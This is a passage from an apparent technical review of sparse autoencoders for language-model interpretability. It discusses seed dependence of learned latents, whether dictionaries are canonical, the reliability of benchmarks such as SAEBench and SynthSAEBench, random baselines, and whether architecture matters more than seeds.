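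Real unstable latents span far more dimensions than a plane. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors uses, was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or more than 450, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Some of this difference may come from the size of the two sets, because there are about 1,600 unstable latents and 8,500 stable ones, and a smaller set of vectors spreads less evenly even if it is random. Agreement between runs about such a large subspace is a modest finding. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that this mechanism produces every unstable latent.

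Runs with different seeds could also learn different features because the dictionary is too small, even if there is no ambiguity about what the features are. Suppose that a network has 1,000 equally rare features and an SAE has only 200 latents for them. Each run learns 200 of the 1,000, and a given latent has a 20% chance of appearing in the next run. The runs differ even though every latent is correct, because each dictionary is incomplete. Features for fragments, such as words beginning with "Tro", look like good candidates for this, since a language has many of them and none is much more useful than the others.

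Song and colleagues found signs of a related effect in synthetic data. When an SAE had 80 latents for 800 true features, the mean correlation between runs was 0.60. Runs also disagreed when the SAE had too many latents. With 160 latents for 80 features, the correlation with the true features was 0.95, but the correlation between runs was only 0.77. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts only the best 80 latents when comparing them with the true features but all 160 when comparing runs. The rest is real ambiguity, because several latents can fit the same feature about equally well, and different runs learn different ones.

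Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the training process, which can stop at many different local optima. If so, some runs should be measurably worse than others. If the cause is ambiguity or a shortage of latents, the runs should learn different dictionaries that reconstruct about equally well. Different explanations can hold for different latents in the same SAE.

Gerasimov and colleagues also used the differences between runs to build a more stable dictionary. They pooled the columns of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 columns with the highest reappearance rates. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary one and contained fewer unstable latents. Its scores on four standard tests were mixed. For example, descriptions of its latents predicted their activity slightly better,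 but it was slightly worse at changing one class of text without affecting others. Some of the chosen latents drifted towards less stable directions during the further training, so those directions evidently help with reconstruction.

### Do larger dictionaries find smaller parts?

Changing the size of an SAE also changes its latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size gives a canonical list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature on it can be divided further).

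Leask and colleagues tested completeness with a method they call stitching, which moves latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. They used eight SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 8, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. In one test, they added the latents of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE one at a time. Latents with no close match in the smaller SAE (a cosine similarity below 0.7), which they call novel latents, tended to reduce the reconstruction error. Latents with a close match tended to increase the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. These latents could instead replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

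Novel latents show that the smaller SAE missed something. Few people would expect 768 latents to cover everything GPT-2 represents, though, and the result is compatible with a finite list of features that a large enough SAE would learn in full.

The evidence that latents are not always atomic is more damaging. Some latents in larger SAEs closely resembled several latents in a smaller one, as if the larger SAE had combined them. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder columns of the first, so that it approximates each column as a sum of a few more basic directions. It split the column for "Einstein" into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These basic directions often resembled the latents of smaller SAEs.

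They attribute the joining to sparsity, as in the earlier example of the red triangle, where one latent for the combination replaces two. The "Einstein" latent also fits the earlier account of absorption, since a text about Einstein is always about a scientist. But the decomposition alone doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. The network could have a separate Einstein feature whose direction happens to lie near those of related features.

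Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and using whichever suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* offers the opposite reading, because about 70% of the latents in its 4,096-latent SAEs persisted in every larger one. Peng and colleagues explain the others as "molecules", mixtures of features that often occur together, which larger SAEs separate. For example, one latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and they could write its direction as a sum of more specific latents from the 131,072-latent SAE. Leask and colleagues do the reverse, dividing the latents of large SAEs into parts that resemble the latents of small ones.

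The two results may not conflict. Peng and colleagues raised k as their SAEs grew, and the theory predicts that larger SAEs will combine features if their L0 is too low. When Leask and colleagues replaced latents from a small SAE with their counterparts from a larger one, the average L0 fell, so the larger SAEs represented the same information with fewer active latents. Both teams would expect combined features in that case.

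However, the molecular account is partly circular, because Peng and colleagues use the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for the true features and so assume that those latents are indivisible. A meta-SAE trained on that dictionary might divide them further. Persistence across dictionary sizes is also weak evidence of persistence across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs agree less across seeds, as one would expect if the extra latents go mostly to rare features while the common ones stay.

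### Seeds in 2019 and seeds now

In the 2019 study, a model could separate the factors well or badly depending on the seed, and with only ten latent variables, a poor run could spoil the whole representation. Changing the seed harms an SAE less. When an SAE is retrained on GPT-2 with a new seed, about half of its latents are almost certain to reappear, and the others can change while the reconstruction stays nearly as good.

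The SAE results are also easier to learn from without labels. Locatello and colleagues found no quantity computed without labels that reliably picked out their better models. Agreement between seeds needs no labels, and Gerasimov and colleagues showed that it is informative. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across seeds collapsed. Descriptions of the latents could still score highly, so a researcher could not have told the untrained network from the trained one by the descriptions alone.

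A stable latent can still be wrong, as the nested features showed, and stable columns can come with unstable codes, as Nelson and colleagues found. An unstable latent is also not necessarily an artefact. Paulo and Belrose describe one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but the second SAE had no similar latent.

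Seed dependence most clearly undermines the hope of listing everything a network represents. Paulo and Belrose mention the idea of using such a list to check that a model will never lie. But the lack of a deception latent in a single SAE is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent deception, since another seed might have produced one. Even with nine seeds, about a third of the latents in the Pythia SAEs had no match, so there is no sign that a few more runs would complete the list.

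Using only one seed can also make results look more robust than they are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection from the same seed. The shared starting weights may therefore explain part of one study's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma.

Someone who wants to edit a network may only need latents from different seeds to have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes that studies report both the share of matched pairs with a high decoder cosine and the share that pass a test of whether removing either latent changes the network's output in the same way. On the image model DINOv2, the second share rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

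## How can a sparse autoencoder be scored when the true features are unknown?

Researchers score SAEs with proxies, which are quantities they can measure without knowing the true features and hope will improve as an SAE recovers more of them. For years the usual proxies were reconstruction error and L0, although an SAE with the wrong dictionary can beat one with the correct dictionary on both. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced a suite of eight evaluations and reported results for more than 200 SAEs. The suite has since become the standard way to compare SAEs.

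One of the eight metrics measures feature absorption, and another tests whether suppressing certain latents makes a model forget hazardous biology. The other six are meant to reflect the general quality of an SAE. Each of them measures feature recovery only if some further assumption holds.

### What the six scores measure

**Reconstruction.** Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the average activation x̄:

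1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

On explained variance, an SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. SAEBench also reports the loss recovered. To measure this, researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and compute the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when the activation is set to zero, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction. The SAE has recovered 7.6 of the 8.0 points, or 95%. This score makes the SAE look better than it is, because a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 is large for a language model, and setting an activation to zero does so much damage that even a flawed reconstruction scores high by comparison.

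Good reconstruction shows that an SAE has recovered the true features only if no wrong dictionary can reconstruct as well at the same sparsity. In an extreme counterexample from Karvonen and colleagues, an SAE of unlimited width with one active latent per input could reconstruct perfectly by memorising a latent for every activation, yet it would explain nothing. The problem also arises at ordinary sizes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four architectures on synthetic data, and three of them explained about 71% of the variance while recovering only 7–9% of the true features.

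**Automatic interpretability.** A language model reads texts that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. A judge, also a language model, uses the description to predict which other texts activate the latent, and the score is the judge's accuracy. This measures recovery if true features have short descriptions and wrong latents don't, but a latent that fuses "red" and "triangle" also has a short description. The test can also be too easy. Korznikov and colleagues gave the judge 50 texts that activated the latent and 50 random ones, so much too broad a description, such as "legal vocabulary" for a latent that responds to one legal phrase, could still score well.

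**Sparse probing** starts with a concept that has labelled examples, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers find the k latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then train a classifier on those latents alone. With k = 1, high accuracy means that one latent tracks the concept. Accuracy measures recovery of the true features only if the network represents the concepts that researchers happened to label and the best latent's accuracy isn't due to chance, which is a real risk when there are 65,000 latents to choose from.

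**Spurious correlation removal (SCR).** Researchers train a classifier to recognise a profession from texts in which profession and gender always go together, so it can rely on either. They then set the N latents most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced texts. If its accuracy was 60% before and 75% after, and a classifier trained on balanced texts reaches 90%, the removal closed half the gap, so the score is 0.5.

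**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** uses several classes, such as four professions, with a classifier for each. Researchers set the N latents that matter most to one classifier to zero and measure how much accuracy each classifier loses. If that classifier loses 20 percentage points and the other three lose 4 on average, the score is the difference, 0.16.

SCR and TPP measure recovery if gender or a profession corresponds to a small set of features and N is about the size of that set. If an SAE stored gender in a single latent, setting N to 10 would also remove nine unrelated latents.

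**RAVEL** scores an SAE by using it to edit facts. The model has learned that Paris is in France and that people there speak French. Researchers encode "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves the language French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended attribute (cause) and how well it leaves the others unchanged (isolation). It measures feature recovery only if the network has separate features for country and language and the edit works because single latents match them. The second condition can fail because the mask can combine many latents that each match neither feature.

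RAVEL scores are also hard to interpret because they average cause and isolation. An edit that does nothing gets about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so a score of 0.5 can mean that the edit had no effect.

### Half of the SAE can be wrong without lowering some scores

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested which scores depend on the encoder and which on the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, so that every latent kept its activations but received another latent's direction.

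Sparse probing scored 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after, and automatic interpretability scored 0.790 both times. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. The first two scores use only the latents' activations, so they don't measure whether the dictionary is right. Readers can easily miss this when a paper reports that its "features" are 90% interpretable, since most of the theory of recovery is about the dictionary.

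### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the network has learned nothing. They made several random versions of each Pythia language model they used, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained word embeddings (the input vectors that represent tokens) and randomised the rest. A third used the weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent meaning.

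They trained TopK SAEs on all of these and sampled 100 latents from each SAE for automatic interpretability scoring. The judge saw texts with some tokens marked and judged whether the marks were correct for the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored relatively low, in line with earlier work on one-layer transformers, but the gap between random and trained networks narrowed as the models grew.

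It may seem odd that random weights produce latents a person can describe, but the inputs already have sparse structure. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse code. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

so the output has the same sparse code with a different dictionary. Text is extremely sparse in this sense, because only one of tens of thousands of tokens occurs at each position, and even a random network gives each token a consistent vector. A latent for the word "however" is then a correct description of that network. Heap and colleagues also found that passing word vectors through a small random network with a nonlinearity made them easier to reconstruct sparsely, so random networks may add sparse structure as well as preserve it. They leave open which effect matters more.

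The SAEs probably found something real, namely the tokens, so the experiment differs from a test in which an SAE finds patterns in pure noise. But the score did not distinguish the tokens from anything the network had learned to compute.

A different measure did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it was usually lower, and the latents didn't become more complex in later layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that agreement between seeds also collapsed on a random GPT-2. Neither measure needs labels, so the problem lies with particular scores, not with label-free evaluation in general.

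### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised the SAE instead. They built three baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay at random values and training changes only the encoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.
- With a frozen encoder, the pattern that triggers each latent is random, and training changes only its threshold and its direction.

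Their headline result is that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). The full results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, are more mixed. The values are averages over three seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
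|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder scored 0.69 and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73, but no single baseline matched the trained SAE on both scores. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds per SAE, the other comparisons may have been too noisy to show a difference.

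Chanin's shuffling test also changes how one should read the table. Sparse probing uses only the encoder, which is trained in the frozen-decoder SAE, so that SAE's 0.692 is not a random baseline. The fair control for probing is the frozen encoder. Its score of 0.638 is well above the 0.5 of random guessing, which supports the worry about luck, but clearly below the trained SAE's 0.721. The frozen encoder also did worse on interpretability. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

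For RAVEL, which does depend on the decoder, the frozen decoder fell well short of the trained SAE. Only the soft-frozen decoder kept up, and it is doubtful that it counts as random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any given feature lying within the region its columns can reach is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that it cannot have learned meaningful directions. But a column can satisfy the limit and still contain a good deal of a feature. If r is the random starting direction and u is a feature perpendicular to it, then

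0.8r + 0.6u

is an allowed column, and its cosine similarity to the feature is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost everything, so such a column exists for practically any feature. It would fail the usual matching threshold of 0.7, but it isn't noise.

A check with tighter limits in the same paper supports this. When the similarity had to stay above 0.95, so that a column could reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a new direction, the RAVEL score fell to 0.681, still far above that of the fully frozen decoder. A small learned component seems to account for much of the score. This is evidence for SAEs, since learning matters, but also against RAVEL as a metric, since a high score doesn't require columns that closely match features.

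The close scores in the other two settings are less informative. On Llama, one frozen SAE had an explained variance of zero and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same architecture. The evaluation therefore hardly works on Llama, and near-equal scores there are little evidence about features.

### What random baselines can and cannot prove

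If an SAE that cannot have recovered the features gets a certain score, the same score cannot prove that another SAE has recovered them. This follows from either experiment and undermines many published arguments of the form "our latents are interpretable, so they are the model's features".

Matching scores don't show that trained SAEs learned nothing, because the test may be too easy to reveal a difference. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs capture nothing beyond what is in a random transformer, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a critique of evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs.

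Chanin compared a trained SAE with one whose weights were all random and whose threshold was set to match the trained SAE's L0. The random SAE scored lower on all six evaluations he ran, but its scores were not low in absolute terms. It reached 0.744 on sparse probing, compared with 0.858 for the trained SAE, and 0.694 on interpretability, compared with 0.790. A reader who saw only the 0.744 might think it came from a weak but working SAE.

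It is better to report an SAE's gap above a baseline than its raw score. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new SAE, on the same data and with several seeds, and interpreting the gap on each metric separately. I'd add that the baseline has to randomise the half of the SAE that the metric uses.

### Noise and training

A score could also be unreliable for more ordinary reasons. Chanin, who helped write SAEBench, audited its scores by checking how noisy they were, which direction they moved during training, and how well they agreed with known features.

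To measure noise, he ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the evaluation seed. From the spread he calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. For TPP with ten latents removed, the required difference is about 0.04, which is larger than the score itself (0.025).

Next he trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens and evaluated them at intervals. Sparse probing, RAVEL and interpretability scores improved with training. SCR and TPP with 500 latents removed got worse, as did SCR with the standard ten latents on both BatchTopK SAEs, so at face value these scores favour the less trained SAE.

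Chanin treats this as a clear failure of the scores, which assumes that more training means better features. That may not hold here, because the SAEs had an L0 of only 50 or 100, and training with too low an L0 can move an SAE away from the true dictionary. A falling score might in principle be right, and checking this requires data where the true features are known.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to score sparse autoencoders against known features. It generates artificial activations from 16,384 features, each with its own random direction. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. The other 5,504 are not in any tree. A few features are common and most are rare. The program makes each activation by selecting which features are active, multiplying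 each one's direction by a random strength and adding up the results.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five architectures and seven values of L0. Each had 4,096 latents, so he assumed it should learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. He measured recovery of the true features with GT-MCC and GT-F1. GT-MCC is the average cosine similarity used earlier to compare two dictionaries, with the true directions in place of the second SAE. GT-F1 measures whether latents are active when their matching features are. He then wrote synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP and checked whether they ranked the SAEs in the same order as GT-MCC and GT-F1. Interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so he could not test them this way.

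The table combines the three tests. The last column is the rank correlation with GT-MCC, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Score | Value on the Gemma SAE | Smallest reliable difference | During training | Correlation with true recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.035 | rises | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Interpretability | 0.84 | 0.016 | rises | not testable |
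| RAVEL | 0.71 | 0.004 | rises | not testable |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.17 | 0.031 | falls for two of four SAEs | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.35 | 0.086 | falls | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.04 | rises | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.35 | 0.039 | falls | 0.60 |

Sparse probing performed best, but it stops distinguishing between SAEs when accuracy nears its maximum. With probes on 16 latents, nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, although their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

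Chanin included a perfect SAE, built from the true features, and SCR with ten latents ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A likely reason is that if one latent holds the unwanted attribute, removing the other nine can only do damage. An SAE that spreads the attribute over ten latents is better suited to the test. This would also explain why removing 500 latents turns the correlation negative, but Chanin didn't test the explanation.

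With ten latents removed, TPP scores correlated with true recovery at 0.42 on features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, where a sound score should show no correlation. On features the SAEs should have learned, TPP scores showed no correlation.

He advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, and prefers a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 labelled datasets instead of five. On the Gemma SAE, the newer form's smallest reliable difference with one latent is 0.004, about a ninth of the older version's.

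SynthSAEBench assumes that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, so a score that works there may fail on curved features such as dates. The correlations also depend on the data. Across three variants with more frequent, rarer or more variable features, the correlation of SCR with true recovery ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each variant had only five trained SAEs, too few for a precise estimate.

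### Known variables in real networks

Synthetic data has true features but involves no real network, so an intermediate option is to use a real network on a task understood well enough that researchers can list the variables it ought to use. Chanin's audit cites Makelov, Lange and Nanda, who did this in 2024 for indirect object identification. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The relevant variables are the two names and the order in which they appear.

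Because researchers write these sentences, they can label every one and use the labels to calculate a direction for each value of each variable. These directions form a supervised dictionary. Researchers can then compare an SAE with this dictionary by testing whether the SAE reconstructs the same activations as well and whether editing its latents changes the answer as cleanly.

A supervised dictionary is still a hypothesis about which variables the network uses. If the network tracks which name occurred twice but never stores the order of the names, for example, a good SAE wouldn't match the labels and would score lower. Editing can expose such mistakes, because changing the activations along a direction the network doesn't use shouldn't change its answer. The larger limitation is that one sentence pattern involves only a handful of variables, while an SAE has tens of thousands of latents,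 so the test covers few of them.

Board games offer more variables, because a program can calculate the whole position after every move. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a transformer trained on chess than from one with random weights, the opposite of their own finding for interpretability on text. They suggest that the difference comes from the data, because simple things in language, such as single words, are already sparse and meaningful, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be sparse in the input. This makes it harder for an SAE to score well on board positions by copying the input.

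Causal tests need no list of variables, at least in principle. Researchers change a latent and check whether the network's output changes as expected from the latent's description. Chanin and colleagues used such a test on the word "short". A successful edit is good evidence that the network uses the latent's direction in that context, but weaker evidence that the direction is one feature, because a combination of features or a slightly wrong direction can have the same effect.

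Karvonen and colleagues designed SCR and TPP to set latents to zero because this removes a concept only if all the latents that carry it have been found, whereas strengthening a few latents can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many. The reasoning is sound, but the implementation was flawed because it removed a fixed number of latents and relied on noisy classifiers. A better version might let the number vary and penalise each extra latent. A high score would then require removing the concept with few latents, which is closer to what recovery means.

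### Metrics in disentanglement research

Disentanglement researchers had trouble agreeing on a score even though they knew the true factors in their toy datasets. Most of the six metrics in the 2019 study were correlated with one another, but how strongly depended on the dataset. One metric, modularity, was not clearly related to the rest.

Those disagreements were about what a good representation is. One could prefer a score that penalizes storing a factor in two variables or one that doesn't, and no fact about the images would settle the choice. The same problem arises with SAEs when the true features are known. On SynthSAEBench, GT-MCC stays high as L0 rises, while GT-F1 falls for most architectures, because latents that are active too often lower GT-F1 much more than GT-MCC. TPP with 500 latents removed correlates with GT-MCC at 0.60 and with GT-F1 at −0.49, so whether it is a decent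 score depends on whether one cares more about the directions or the activations.

On a real language model, the scores conflict, and nobody can settle the conflict by checking against the true features, because they are unknown. In SAEBench, wider SAEs scored better on interpretability and loss recovered, but for most architectures they scored worse on absorption and SCR. Interpretability was often better at a low L0, while RAVEL and TPP scores were best at an L0 above 400.

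Chanin found that different scores gave more similar rankings when the SAEs differed greatly. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for four very different SAEs, but 0.08 for four variants of one architecture, where the choice of seed often mattered more than the choice of variant. Researchers who improve SAEs step by step mostly compare close variants like these.

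## Does the choice of architecture matter more than seeds and hyperparameters?

Whether architecture matters more depends on how different the architectures are and what researchers measure. Architecture reliably affects how well an SAE reconstructs activations, and in some synthetic data it determines whether an SAE finds the true features. On proxy scores for real language models, small changes to one architecture often matter less than the seed. In the 2019 disentanglement study, the method explained 37% of the variation in scores and the seed about 41%, so the result was less one-sided than its usual summary.

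### How the 2019 study divided up the variation

The six methods in the 2019 study were different training objectives for the same network. The closest SAE counterpart to these objectives is the rule that enforces sparsity, which is most of what SAE papers mean by architecture.

Locatello and colleagues measured how well the method alone predicts a model's disentanglement score. They used least squares, which here predicts that each model gets the average score for its method. Suppose method A scores 0.4 and 0.6 with two seeds, and method B scores 0.6 and 0.8. The overall average is 0.6, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.08. The squared distances from each method's own average (0.5 for A and 0.7 for B) add up to 0.04. The method therefore explains half the variance, and the seeds account for the other half.

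The real calculation used 1,800 models for each dataset and metric, covering six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 seeds. Method alone explained 37% of the variance on average, while the 36 combinations of method and strength explained 59%. The other 41% is variation between models that differ only in their seed. With 50 models per combination, chance alone would explain only about 2%, so these figures are not an artefact of having many combinations.

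The study used combinations of method and penalty strength because the penalties are not comparable across methods. A strength of 10 means something different in each, so the effect of strength cannot be separated from the method. Strength adds 22 points within methods, less than the method's 37. Seeds and hyperparameters together matter more than the method, and the seed alone matters slightly more than the method.

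The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Averaging the study's figures over its six metrics gives:

| Dataset | Explained by method | Explained by method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 64% | 36% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 32% | 68% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 77% | 23% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 56% | 44% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% | 60% |
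| SmallNORB | 65% | 83% | 17% |

The method explained most of the variance on SmallNORB, a dataset of toy photographs, and on Scream-dSprites, which places the dSprites shapes on patches of Munch's *The Scream*. On Cars3D, method and strength together explained only 4% of the variance in one metric, Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE score.

The choice of method can explain a large share of the variance in scores without helping someone choose a method. One of the six methods, AnnealedVAE, did poorly on Scream-dSprites, and a single failure like this increases the method's share without showing which of the other five is best. The shares also depend on what the team tried. A wider range of regularization strengths would probably have increased the share due to strength and reduced the others.

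Choosing a good method and strength still helped anyone with labels. If the best combination was picked using one seed and then trained with another seed on the same dataset, it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model on the same metric in 80.7% of trials. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets. It reports the same 37% and 59%, and 81.9% for the test with a new seed.

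### Four variants of one sparse autoencoder

Chanin did a similar calculation for SAEs on a much smaller scale. He compared four Matryoshka SAEs, each with 32,768 latents and k = 100, trained on 300 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They differed only in the number of inner dictionary sizes (one to four) sampled at random at each training step. He trained each variant with three seeds and scored nine snapshots of each run, which gave 108 scores per metric. He divided the variance into differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between snapshots of the same run.

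| Metric | Between variants | Between seeds | Between snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Newer sparse probing, one latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Interpretability | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Older sparse probing, one latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

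Chanin simulated the same design with pure noise and found that the variants' share of the variance exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials. In his real data, it exceeded 0.20 on only seven of 34 metrics. Three of these measure reconstruction, one is the fraction of latents that are ever active, two are versions of the newer sparse probing, and one is RAVEL. On 22 of the 34 metrics, the seed accounted for more variance than the variant.

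RAVEL probably shouldn't be on the list of seven. The simulation treats all 108 scores as independent, but the nine snapshots of each run share a seed, so a lucky seed raises all nine. An analysis of variance that compares the differences between variants with the differences between seeds gives RAVEL an F value just under 3, below the roughly 4.1 needed for significance at the 5% level. The seeds also ranked the four variants differently on RAVEL, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. The two probing metrics would pass this stricter test.

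On reconstruction, by contrast, all three seeds ranked the variants in the same order. Drawing one inner size per step gave the lowest error and drawing four gave the highest. Much of the variation between snapshots is steady improvement during training, so the variants' share of that variation, 0.39, understates how consistent the difference is. But on the newer sparse probing metric with five latents, the variant with two inner sizes scored best in every seed, so the best variant differed even between metrics that gave consistent results.

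On nine of the 34 metrics, including SCR and TPP with the standard ten latents, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds. Chanin warns against reading much into this count, because if the winners were random, all three seeds would have different winners 38% of the time, or on about 13 metrics.

The metrics' rankings of these variants were also almost independent of one another. Even the older sparse probing metric's rankings with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4. The rankings agreed better on the four very different SAEs, which were BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each with k = 50 and k = 100. Some of that agreement may therefore come from the difference in k, and Chanin trained only one seed of each.

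His variance split is a weak test of whether architecture matters, because the variants are settings of one architecture, much like different penalty strengths within one method in 2019. It is a better test of the claims in a common kind of paper, which makes a small change to an existing SAE, trains each version once and reports a higher score. On most of these metrics, such a result could easily come from the seed.

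### An early repeat on formal languages

Menon and colleagues had earlier looked for the 2019 pattern in SAEs, using three formal languages. Dyck-2 consists of correctly matched brackets, Expr of arithmetic expressions, and English of simple sentences with a subject, verb and object. The SAEs had between 128 and 1,024 latents and used either an L1 penalty or TopK. The table gives the percentage of valid outputs when the transformer runs on the SAE's reconstructions, averaged over dictionary sizes and sparsity settings. The last four columns show which quantities the team rescaled.

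| Language | Sparsity rule | None | Inputs and decoder columns | Inputs only | Inputs and reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | L1 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Dyck-2 | TopK | 49.27 | 3.48 | 50.02 | 0.06 |
| Expr | L1 | 33.31 | 6.50 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Expr | TopK | 99.88 | 69.14 | 99.76 | 0.0 |
| English | L1 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| English | TopK | 92.46 | 50.12 | 80.79 | 0.37 |

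The versions that rescale the decoder columns also have an extra learned offset.

The table shows a clearer pattern than the team's conclusion of no clear trend suggests. TopK did better than L1 in 11 of 12 comparisons. With TopK, either no rescaling or rescaling only the inputs worked best in every language, rescaling the columns was worse, and rescaling the reconstructions left almost no valid outputs. The table averages over settings, so it can't show how much the seed matters.

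These large gaps may still be weak evidence about TopK and L1 in general. L1 SAEs reconstruct the activations of real language models reasonably well, so an accuracy of 0.01% suggests that the penalties were too strong or that training failed. Rescaling the reconstructions may fail because it gives the transformer's next layer vectors of the wrong length. If the length of the decoder columns isn't fixed, an L1 SAE can also lower its penalty by shrinking its codes and lengthening its columns, without making the codes any sparser.

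The experiment is therefore good evidence that an ordinary preprocessing choice can ruin an SAE. It is much weaker evidence that one sparsity rule is better than another, because the L1 SAEs may have been poorly tuned.

### When the architecture decides the result

The clearest evidence that architecture matters comes from the synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder column had a high cosine similarity with it.

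In the first version, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a column with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In the second version, where the features' frequencies ranged from about three in a million to 6%, three architectures recovered only 7–9% of the features. TopK recovered 43% with the same explained variance, about 71%. All four found almost exclusively the most common features. Matryoshka SAEs found somewhat more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common. About a third of the features were active on fewer than one input in 10,000, so a low score may partly reflect how rarely they appeared in training.

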